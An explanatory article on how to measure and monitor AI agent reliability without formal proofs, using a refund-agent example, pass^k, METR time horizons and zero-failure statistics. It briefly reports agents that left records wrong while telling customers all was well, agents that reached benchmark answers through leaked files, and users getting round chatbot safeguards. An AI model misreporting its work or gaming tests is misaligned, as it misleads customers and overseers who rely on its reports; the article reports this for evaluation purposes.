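# Measuring and monitoring the reliability of AI systems in live use before formal guarantees exist

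## What reliability means for an AI system, and what a guarantee would be

The reliability of a system is the probability that it does what it is meant to do, under stated conditions, over a stated amount of use. Engineers estimate it for flight controls, telephone switches and reactor shutdown systems. AI systems are harder to assess. They already change bookings, write software and drive cars, but nobody can prove in advance how one will behave across everything its users may ask. Developers therefore have to define what counts as a failure, measure how often it happens and keep monitoring the system once people use it. Most of the theory comes from software engineering and self-driving car testing. Much of the recent evidence concerns language models and AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software.

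Suppose an online shop puts an AI agent in charge of refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent finds the order, checks the case against the returns policy and asks for any missing information. It then sends the money through a payment tool, declines the request, or passes the case to an employee. We can't yet say whether this agent is reliable, because the shop hasn't specified what counts as a mishandled refund request, which customers and goods to include, or how many requests to consider.

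### Failures, rates and severity

A failure is an outcome or action that violates a standard written before anyone examines the data. The standard is written first because someone who has already read the logs can usually find a reason not to count an awkward case. A grader, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, then applies the standard to each recorded case.

Writing the definition takes care. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built a benchmark of 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds. An agent passes their refund scenario only if the order ends in the right state, the refund has its proper effect and no unrelated customer or item has changed. Checking the shop's records matters because in about a tenth of failed attempts the agent made a change that left them wrong, sometimes while telling the customer that all was well.

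Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, would also count unacceptable conduct as a failure, even when the result is acceptable. An agent that issues a correct refund but reads another customer's file in the process has failed. They count some refusals as successes, such as when an agent notices it lacks grounds for a decision and calls in a person. The shop would want to limit such handovers, because otherwise an agent that handed every case to a person would have a perfect record.

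To interpret a count of twelve failures, the shop needs to know its exposure, the amount of use in which failures could have occurred. The failure rate is failures divided by exposure, so twelve wrong decisions in 4,000 requests is a rate of 0.3%, and twelve in 400 is 3%. Pan and colleagues show why a count alone is not enough to compare reliability, using the records of companies testing self-driving cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars dropped out of autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times. Per thousand miles, however, Waymo's cars did so 0.083 times and Zoox's 0.593 times, about seven times as often.

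The unit of exposure is a choice. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend a rate over time for equipment that controls a process continuously, and a probability of failure per demand for equipment that acts only when called upon, such as an emergency shutdown system. For aircraft controls, they suggest counting per flight instead of per hour because the danger is greatest at take-off and landing. A refund agent acts only when it receives a request, so requests are the natural unit. Tool calls would be a better unit if the shop suspected that long, complicated cases give the agent more chances to go wrong.

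Severity is how much harm a failure does, and it needs a judgement of its own, separate from how often failures happen. A simple measure of risk, which Pan and colleagues give, multiplies the two:

risk ≈ P(violation) × expected severity, given a violation

Suppose one agent overpays by €5 in one request out of 100, and another overpays by €5,000 in one out of 100,000. Both cost a small shop an average of five cents per request, but the shop could absorb the first kind of error indefinitely and might not survive a run of the second. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves safety violations out of its overall reliability score. Averaging would hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

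Lagging indicators count harm that has occurred, such as money a shop has paid to the wrong person. Leading indicators count events that suggest future harm, such as near misses in which an employee catches a wrong refund just before the payment goes out. In the California records, a collision would be a lagging indicator and an exit from autonomous mode (a disengagement) a leading one. Leading indicators are attractive because they arrive sooner and in larger numbers, but they can be poor proxies for harm. Pan and colleagues point out that dangerous driving that no human interrupts is never recorded as a disengagement. Similarly, a wrong refund that no employee looks at won't be counted as a near miss.

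### The three parts of a reliability claim

Pan and colleagues hold that a claim of reliability needs a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence. The operating envelope is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions the claim covers. The shop might announce, for example, that its agent gets fewer than one request in 200 wrong. Without a failure definition, nobody can tell whether "wrong" includes refusing a customer who deserved the money. If the shop leaves out the envelope, people will apply a figure from ordinary weeks in spring to the Christmas rush and to fraudsters who have learned which stories work. Without evidence, nobody has grounds to believe the figure.

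People most often leave the envelope out of a reliability claim. Littlewood and Strigini noted that engineers speak loosely of a software product's reliability when they mean its reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can perform very differently at different sites. A usable claim for the refund agent might be that from March to May, on English-language requests under €200 from registered customers, it failed by the written definition 12 times in 4,000 requests, as judged by two employees who read every case. Inferring from this record how the agent will perform on the next 4,000 requests takes statistics, and is surprisingly awkward when the record shows no failures.

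A reliability claim also applies to the whole configuration: the model, its prompt, the documents it consults, its tools and its permissions. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, which the language model presents as current and a technician then follows. Each component seems to have worked, but the repair is wrong. A refund agent with last year's returns policy in its index would fail in the same way. Pan and colleagues say that evidence must come from the exact configuration in use, and that any change to the prompt, policy, model, tools or workflow requires a new test of whatever it affects. Permissions mainly affect how severe a failure can be, since the same model can do far more damage with an unlimited payment tool than with one capped at €50.

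Live tests have the same property. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports on a customer-support agent for referral programmes. Its developers ran an A/B test, a live comparison between versions of a product. The test compared complete systems, each with its knowledge base, tools, surrounding software and model, so it cannot show which part produced the result. The agent could only look things up. The paper explicitly does not extend its findings to agents with wider authority, and a shop that gave such an agent a payment tool would have almost no relevant evidence.

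### Capability and reliability

An agent's capability is whether it can do a task, while its reliability is how often it does the task and what happens when it fails. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each task. Qwen3.8-27B, a model with freely downloadable weights, solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate on a single attempt, at 66.5%, and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. These rates come from chosen tasks with simulated customers, so they don't predict how an agent would do in a real shop, but they do show that a successful demonstration is weak evidence of dependable service.

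Rabanser and colleagues note that a less capable system can also be highly reliable within the range of tasks it can handle. A ten-line program that refunds any unopened item returned within 14 days cannot discuss a broken kettle, but it applies its refund rule the same way every time. They add that two agents can have the same average accuracy even if one fails predictably on certain tasks and the other fails at random. If the shop's agent fails only on orders paid partly with gift cards, employees can take those orders, but if it fails at random, they cannot tell in advance which orders to take.

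### What a formal guarantee is

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system, described by a model, satisfies a written specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out what such a guarantee would require for AI. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The proof holds for every case the world model admits, including those missing from the sample that testers try. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day.

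Such proofs exist for small neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification tools. Each problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs. Within a time limit, the tool must prove that every permitted input leads to a permitted output or produce a counterexample. In one typical problem, the inputs are all versions of a photograph in which each colour value has shifted by at most 1/255 of its range, and the tool has to show that the network's label for the picture stays the same. The largest network in the 2026 contest had 138 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. One set of problems used two vision transformers, small relatives of today's language models, with roughly 70,000 parameters each. By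 comparison, Kimi-K3, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested, has 2.8 trillion parameters.

Faster tools may narrow that gap, but a refund agent would still lack a specification. "The customer gets what the policy, fairly read, entitles them to" is much harder to write as mathematics than "the label stays the same", and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even "harm" is hard to formalise in general. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for language-model agents. They found no system that gives formal safety guarantees for an agent's plan over a whole task, and they identify specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept their meaning. The exact figures could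 easily change, since they come from a single benchmark, but mistranslation is dangerous because a verifier given the wrong rule can produce a valid proof of the wrong thing.

The world model is missing too, because nobody has a mathematical description of what customers write. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) has the more modest goal of a formal bound on the probability that a model produces harmful output. Even a tight bound for one prompt would be far from a guarantee for an agent that receives new text with every request.

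Some narrow promises can be guaranteed. For example, a few lines of ordinary code between the agent and the payment system can ensure that no refund exceeds the recorded price of the order, whatever the model produces. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows the limits of such guarantees. For a language model that can produce any finite text, a filter can block everything forbidden and let through everything permissible if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy. An algorithm can do this for a price cap. For policies where no algorithm can, a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The paper recommends that policymakers distinguish between proved guarantees, measured reliability and untested expectation, and the same distinction would be useful to a shop's managers.

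### What a proof leaves open

Littlewood and Strigini saw two weaknesses in proofs of software. A proof may contain mistakes, though they expected better techniques to reduce this problem. They thought it a more fundamental weakness that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, which may not match the real ones.

Software now checks proofs mechanically, and AI agents write them cheaply. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, discuss a project by Anthropic and Theorem that used an agent to try to prove that 239 small test programs for 123 open-source libraries never crash. They then construct an example library that returns data in pieces, with a test program that opens a file, reads once and closes it. The test program can be proved safe for every input up to 64 megabytes. Yet a program that uses the library to read 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte file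 will read 16 bytes past the end. The proof is correct, but it covers only programs that read once. Lim and colleagues conclude that the hard part is now deciding what to prove.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post of April 2026, describes a file-compression program written by AI agents. The agents had also proved the program's core correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The blogger had another agent test the program on more than 105 million inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, which is a remarkable result for software of this kind. It did find a memory error in Lean's own runtime, which every Lean proof depends on, and a crash in the part of the program that reads archive files, for which nobody had written a specification.

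Littlewood and Strigini also describe a way to put this leftover doubt into numbers. Let A stand for the event that the assumptions behind the proof hold, and suppose, pessimistically, that the system fails whenever they do not. Then

P(failure) ≤ P(failure | A) × P(A) + (1 − P(A))

A flawless proof makes the first term zero and leaves 1 − P(A). If the shop is 99% sure that its formal description fits its real customers, prices and payment system, the chance of failure can still be as high as 1% even with such a proof. To reduce that risk, someone has to compare the description with what happens in use.

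### Working without a proof

The shop can therefore have a proof for its price cap but not for the job as a whole. People disagree about whether developers of more dangerous systems should wait until they have such a proof. Those who go ahead without one can work in a loop similar to the life cycle that Pan and colleagues recommend. The developer defines failure and the envelope, tests the agent, and uses the results to predict how often it will fail in live use. Once the agent is live, the developer monitors it, intervenes when something goes wrong, repairs the fault, and checks that the failure rate has fallen before allowing more customers, larger sums or fewer human checks. Raising the refund limit from €50 to €500 changes the envelope, so the record from the €50 limit no longer covers the whole claim, and the developer restarts the loop from the definition of failure.

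## Measuring more than the average success rate

The shop will first test its refund agent on practice requests. Suppose the agent handles 90% of them correctly. That average could come from an agent with a 90% chance of success on every kind of request, or from a very different agent that always succeeds on nine of ten equally common kinds and always fails on the tenth.

The two agents differ in how consistently they handle repeated requests of the same kind. If eight customers send the same randomly chosen kind of request, the chance that all eight get the right result is 0.9⁸, or 0.43, with the first agent and 0.90 with the second.

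### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers measure this difference with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. With a single attempt, both equal the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Over eight attempts, the first agent's pass@8 is almost exactly 1 and the second's stays at 0.90, while pass^8 ranks them in the opposite order. Pass@k suits work in which someone can easily pick out the good attempt, such as writing a proof that software then checks. A refund agent sends the money on its first attempt, so the shop should care about pass^k.

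Testers estimate both from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

An agent that succeeds in five of six runs scores 1 on pass@4, because any four of those runs include a success. It scores only 1/3 on pass^4, because all four runs succeed in just five of the fifteen possible sets of four.

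*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants with changes such as different names or a different layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The strictest measure, family pass^4, is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The table gives the results for the five best models and, for comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, which came twelfth.

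| Model | One try | One question, 4 out of 4 | Whole family, 16 out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five models score 96% to 98% on a single try but average 86% on the strictest measure. Repeating the same question lowers their scores only a little, and most of the drop appears when the variants are added. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 2.2% chance of error on every try, it would get a whole family right only about 70% of the time. It does so 92.4% of the time, so its errors must cluster on particular questions, which makes it more like the second refund agent than the first. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall comes from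 questions that a model got wrong all six times and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

The questions that cause failures are hard to find. Among the twelve best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who tried only one of those three would have seen no failures. Different models also tend to fail on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. Using a second model to check the first therefore gives less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

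These scores don't show how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of an earlier group of models had got wrong. They also don't show that people do better. Individual people, working without tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody measured how consistent people are across the variants. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to reduce them. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high instead of low effort, its family score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. If the agent judges photographs of broken kettles, the shop should test that part separately and shouldn't expect more reasoning to fix its mistakes.

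### Twelve measures in four groups

Operators need to know more than whether an agent succeeds repeatedly. An agent may also fail when a customer rephrases a request, or be confident when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues studied how industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making assess reliability, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change, predictability is whether its confidence matches its results, and safety is whether the harm from its failures stays within bounds. They turned these concerns into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

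| Group | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Trajectory, by type | Whether repeated runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Trajectory, by order | Whether they take the actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady cost, time and the number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors |
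| | Environment | Accuracy when field names, date formats and the like change |
| | Prompts | Accuracy when someone rewords the instruction |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks given 80% confidence succeed 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | How close confidence comes to the actual outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | How often the agent completes a task without breaking a rule |
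| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

For outcome consistency, testers run each task several times, find its success rate p, and average this quantity over all tasks:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. A task that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. An early version of the study gave a 0 to every task with mixed results. The team explains on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a web page with updated results, that the original formula overstated the spread between runs. The published version corrects the error.

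Each robustness measure is a ratio, capped at 1:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions

The score compares an agent only with its own normal performance, so a poor agent can get a perfect score. For example, an agent that solves 17% of its tasks normally and 17% when its tools fail scores 1.

For predictability, the agent rates its own confidence after each task. Let c be its stated confidence, and let y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then

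Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Suppose the refund agent states 90% confidence on every request and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help an employee decide which refunds to check. This problem shows up in the agent's discrimination, which is the share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. An agent with no insight into its own errors scores about 0.5. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, but in this example it is still a high 0.91, where 1 is perfect, because an agent that is usually right and usually confident can't have a large average error.

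The safety score combines the frequency of violations with their severity:

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity score)

The safety score weights minor violations at 0.25, medium ones at 0.5 and serious ones at 1, which can make an agent look safer than it is. One agent on the Princeton tracker scores 0.97, although it broke a rule in about 6% of its tasks and the typical violation was of medium severity. At that rate, a shop that used the agent for 4,000 requests would have about 240 violations.

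The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and it excludes safety. The Brier score measures predictability, but an agent with no insight into its errors can improve that score by succeeding more often. The overall score therefore depends more on accuracy than its designers intended, and a buyer learns more from the separate measures.

### What the twelve measures found

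Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which may have to browse the web, read files and run code. τ-bench simulates customer service, including refunds, and an agent passes only if the database ends in the right state. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the team used only the other 26.

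Each agent attempted every task five times, with deliberate randomness in the model's output turned off where the model allowed it. The team then reworded each instruction five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats that the tools used. A language model judged whether the agents had broken any rules, which adds its own errors.

Accuracy rose steeply over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. The newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to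 audit.

An agent's scores on the Princeton tracker can differ widely from one measure to another. The most accurate agent, at 80.0%, ranks third for overall reliability. Its discrimination score of 0.54 is tied for the lowest among the 15 agents, so its confidence is almost no help in deciding which answers to check. The least accurate agent solves only 16.7% of its tasks but has the fifth-best outcome consistency, because it fails so consistently from run to run.

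Surprisingly, the agents handled broken tools better than reworded instructions. Twelve of the 15 kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy when tools broke, but only two did when the instructions were reworded. This is a problem for a shop, because its payment system fails only occasionally, while its customers word their requests differently all the time. Wrong charges and refunds, which affect a shop even more directly, were the most common rule violations on τ-bench, although the newest models broke far fewer rules overall.

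This evidence is limited because the sample of airline tasks was small (26) and the team tried only one software framework for each benchmark. The team also had to correct some GAIA results after discovering that agents could reach the answers, in one case through a file that contained them and in others through copies of the benchmark online. It closed these routes before the final version. None of the 15 models is among today's strongest, so the study cannot show whether the gap between accuracy and reliability has since narrowed. Results from Kelly and colleagues suggest that a gap remains, but they tested models on single questions rather than the long tasks that agents carry out.

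Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measures even as models become more capable. They accept that these measures would be redundant for a model capable enough never to err. But as long as models err, two with equal accuracy can call for quite different precautions, they argue. They add that developers keep moving to harder tasks, on which models do err.

Rabanser and colleagues warn that people could use good reliability scores to justify premature deployment if they treated them as sufficient when they are only necessary. A developer can tune an agent to the measures without removing the underlying faults, and an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing something its user never wanted. The shop could reasonably refuse to launch an agent with poor scores, but an agent with good scores would still need human oversight, trials in a closed environment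 and monitoring once customers start using it.

### How success falls as tasks get longer

An average also mixes short tasks with long ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, accounts for task length with a measure called the time horizon, described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the time they take sets each task's length. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to task length. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent can work unattended.

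*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. METR had needed the new tasks because its previous set gave unreliable results above 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example from March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

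A 50% success rate is remarkable for a task that would take a person 27 hours, but few businesses could use an agent that fails half the time. They need to know what length of task the agent completes 80% or 99% of the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to work this out. Suppose an agent has the same chance of going fatally wrong in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would take. Its success rate then halves with every additional T₅₀ of task length, where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, much as a radioactive sample decays:

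P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t / T₅₀)

The horizon for any success rate p follows from this:

t = T₅₀ × log₂(1/p)

The multiplier is 0.322 for p = 0.8 and 0.0145 for p = 0.99, so a 27-hour horizon at 50% implies about 8.7 hours at 80% and 23 minutes at 99%.

METR's published 80% horizons offer a check on this constant-hazard model. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes them for two 2025 AI models, GPT-5 and o3. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, from which a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 25 minutes. For o3, with a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, the prediction is 30 minutes and METR's figure was 20. Both agents did worse on short tasks than a constant hazard implies, though the test is weak because METR reads each agent's two horizons off the same fitted curve.

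Ord has since given up the constant hazard. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post of February 2026, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the scale, and k determines how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was significantly below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. At k = 0.6, the predicted 80% horizons are 21 minutes for GPT-5 and 14 minutes for o3. These predictions are somewhat too short, whereas the constant-hazard predictions were too long.

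A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a falling hazard even if the hazard within each task were constant. Agents fail most hard tasks of any length, so their successes on long tasks come mostly from the easy ones, and the success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer still. METR has direct evidence of such a mixture. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% success rate is therefore partly an average of two extremes, like the second refund agent's 90%.

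The shape of the curve matters most at the high success rates that a business needs. With k = 0.6, a 27-hour horizon at 50% implies about four hours at 80% and less than a minute and a half at 99%. The constant-hazard model gave 23 minutes at 99%. A refund might take an employee five minutes. If refunds behave like METR's software tasks, which is a generous assumption, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would mishandle about nine of 4,000 such requests under a constant hazard and about 85 with k = 0.6.

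The falling hazard is only one candidate, and METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's. Ord notes that the two curves give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. He leans slightly towards Hamilton's but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, drops the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people need. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, the relation was close to linear at most lengths but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and o3 both lie in this flat range, where a small change in the measured success rate would change the horizon a lot.

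The human completion times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The rate at which horizons double barely changed in any version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than the figure for any one model.

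METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and flaws in the tasks would strongly affect the result. If one task in a hundred has a wrong answer key, an agent that never fails will appear to succeed 99% of the time.

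## How much a record without failures can show

Suppose the shop's refund agent handles 4,000 requests, and the two employees who read every case find nothing wrong. The agent's observed failure rate is zero, but its true rate is probably higher. An agent that fails once in 10,000 requests would handle 4,000 without a failure two times out of three. The shop therefore needs to know how high the true rate could be, given the clean record.

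### The rule of three

Let p be the agent's failure rate, and suppose that requests are independent, so that a failure on one makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as the failure rate rises, until a clean record would take too much luck to be believable. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

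Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system handles n requests without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/n. After 4,000 such requests, the bound is 3/4,000, or about one in 1,333. A bound of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 requests without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

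With one failure on record, the 3 rises to 4.7, and with two it rises to 6.3. For 12 failures in 4,000 requests it is 19.4, and dividing by 4,000 gives an upper bound of 0.49%. That record would only just support a claim that the agent gets fewer than one request in 200 wrong.

95% confidence in a bound means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The probability that the rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the assessor believed beforehand.

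Doctors use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and says that regulators require it. It also mentions that the rule can suggest a much higher frequency than the true one. If none of 300 patients has a stroke, the upper bound is 1%, even if the drug never causes strokes.

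### Hundreds of millions of miles

The rule becomes discouraging when failures have to be very rare. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the chance of getting through a mile without a death and C is the confidence required, then

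n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

This is the exact form of the rule of three. At 95% confidence, it gives a requirement of 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even then, the developer would have only an upper bound on the death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A safer car would need even longer because its failures would be rarer.

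Common failures are much easier to measure. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so just under four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a system matches them. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. That is about 64 crashes, compared with about 203 for human drivers over the same distance, a difference far too large to be luck. Human drivers would cause only about half a death on average over that distance, so a record without deaths would show very little.

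The largest fleet, Waymo's, has now almost reached RAND's distance of 275 million miles. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) reports the company's figure of 271 million miles without a driver. But RAND's distance is enough only if nobody dies, and one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same throughout, whereas developers normally update their cars as they go. The human benchmark covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, whose death rate per mile is about 20 times the average.

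### The chance that the record stays clean

The shop can't directly use an upper bound to predict how its next 4,000 requests will go. To make such predictions, Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the data.

Let λ be the failure rate per hour, so that the chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt). To represent an assessor with no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini treated every value of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the updated distribution is t₀e^(−λt₀), which favours low rates. Averaging the chance of surviving a further t hours over this distribution gives

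P(no failure in a further t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability of no failure is one half. The formula works for requests as well as hours, so after 4,000 clean requests, the next 4,000 have an even chance of being clean. The next 400 have a 91% chance, and the next 40,000 have a 9% chance. To be 95% sure of 4,000 more clean requests, the shop would need a record of 76,000 clean requests. Engineers who widen a system's use in stages make a similar prediction for a limited stretch of future use, which they call the confidence horizon.

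Littlewood and Strigini considered aircraft equipment that was allowed to fail less than once in a billion hours. An assessor without prior knowledge would have to see such a system run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing before giving it an even chance of surviving another billion.

They admitted that their prior was unrealistic. It gives as much weight to a rate between 100 and 101 failures per hour as to a rate between zero and one, and no engineer thinks that way about a finished product. But even with a realistic prior, a short test can't by itself support a claim about a much longer period. They considered an assessor who wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without one. In one of their examples, the assessor has to believe before the test that the chance is 45.8%. The test adds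 only about four percentage points, so nearly all of the conclusion comes from the assessor's prior belief.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Since prior beliefs matter so much, assessors should state only the ones they can defend. A complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence for that much detail. Assessors usually choose a convenient mathematical curve, which brings in assumptions they never meant to make. Those assumptions can determine the result when the data contain no failures, though they hardly matter when there are many.

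In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that belief, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion about the car's safety.

Zhao and colleagues worked this out for RAND's problem. Let p be the human death rate per mile, ε a rate a hundred times lower, and θ the prior confidence that the car's rate is no higher than ε. In the worst case, the car's rate is exactly ε with probability θ and just above p with probability 1 − θ. A car slightly worse than a human driver is the hardest kind of bad car to detect, since it would usually have a long clean record too. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is

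θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Setting this equal to c and solving for n gives, very nearly,

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

The table shows the result for c = 95%. Zhao and colleagues give the figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the same formula.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
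| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs about 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. One who starts at 50% needs almost exactly RAND's distance, and one who starts at 95% needs none. The 69 million miles raise the first assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%, so most of that confidence comes from whatever justified the 90%.

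The reduction in required miles also disappears if somebody dies. Under the RAND method, one death raises the requirement from 275 million to 435 million miles. In the conservative calculation with 90% prior confidence, one death raises it from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. This increase is larger because the assessor had been confident that the car was safe enough to make a death very unlikely, and the death counts heavily against that belief.

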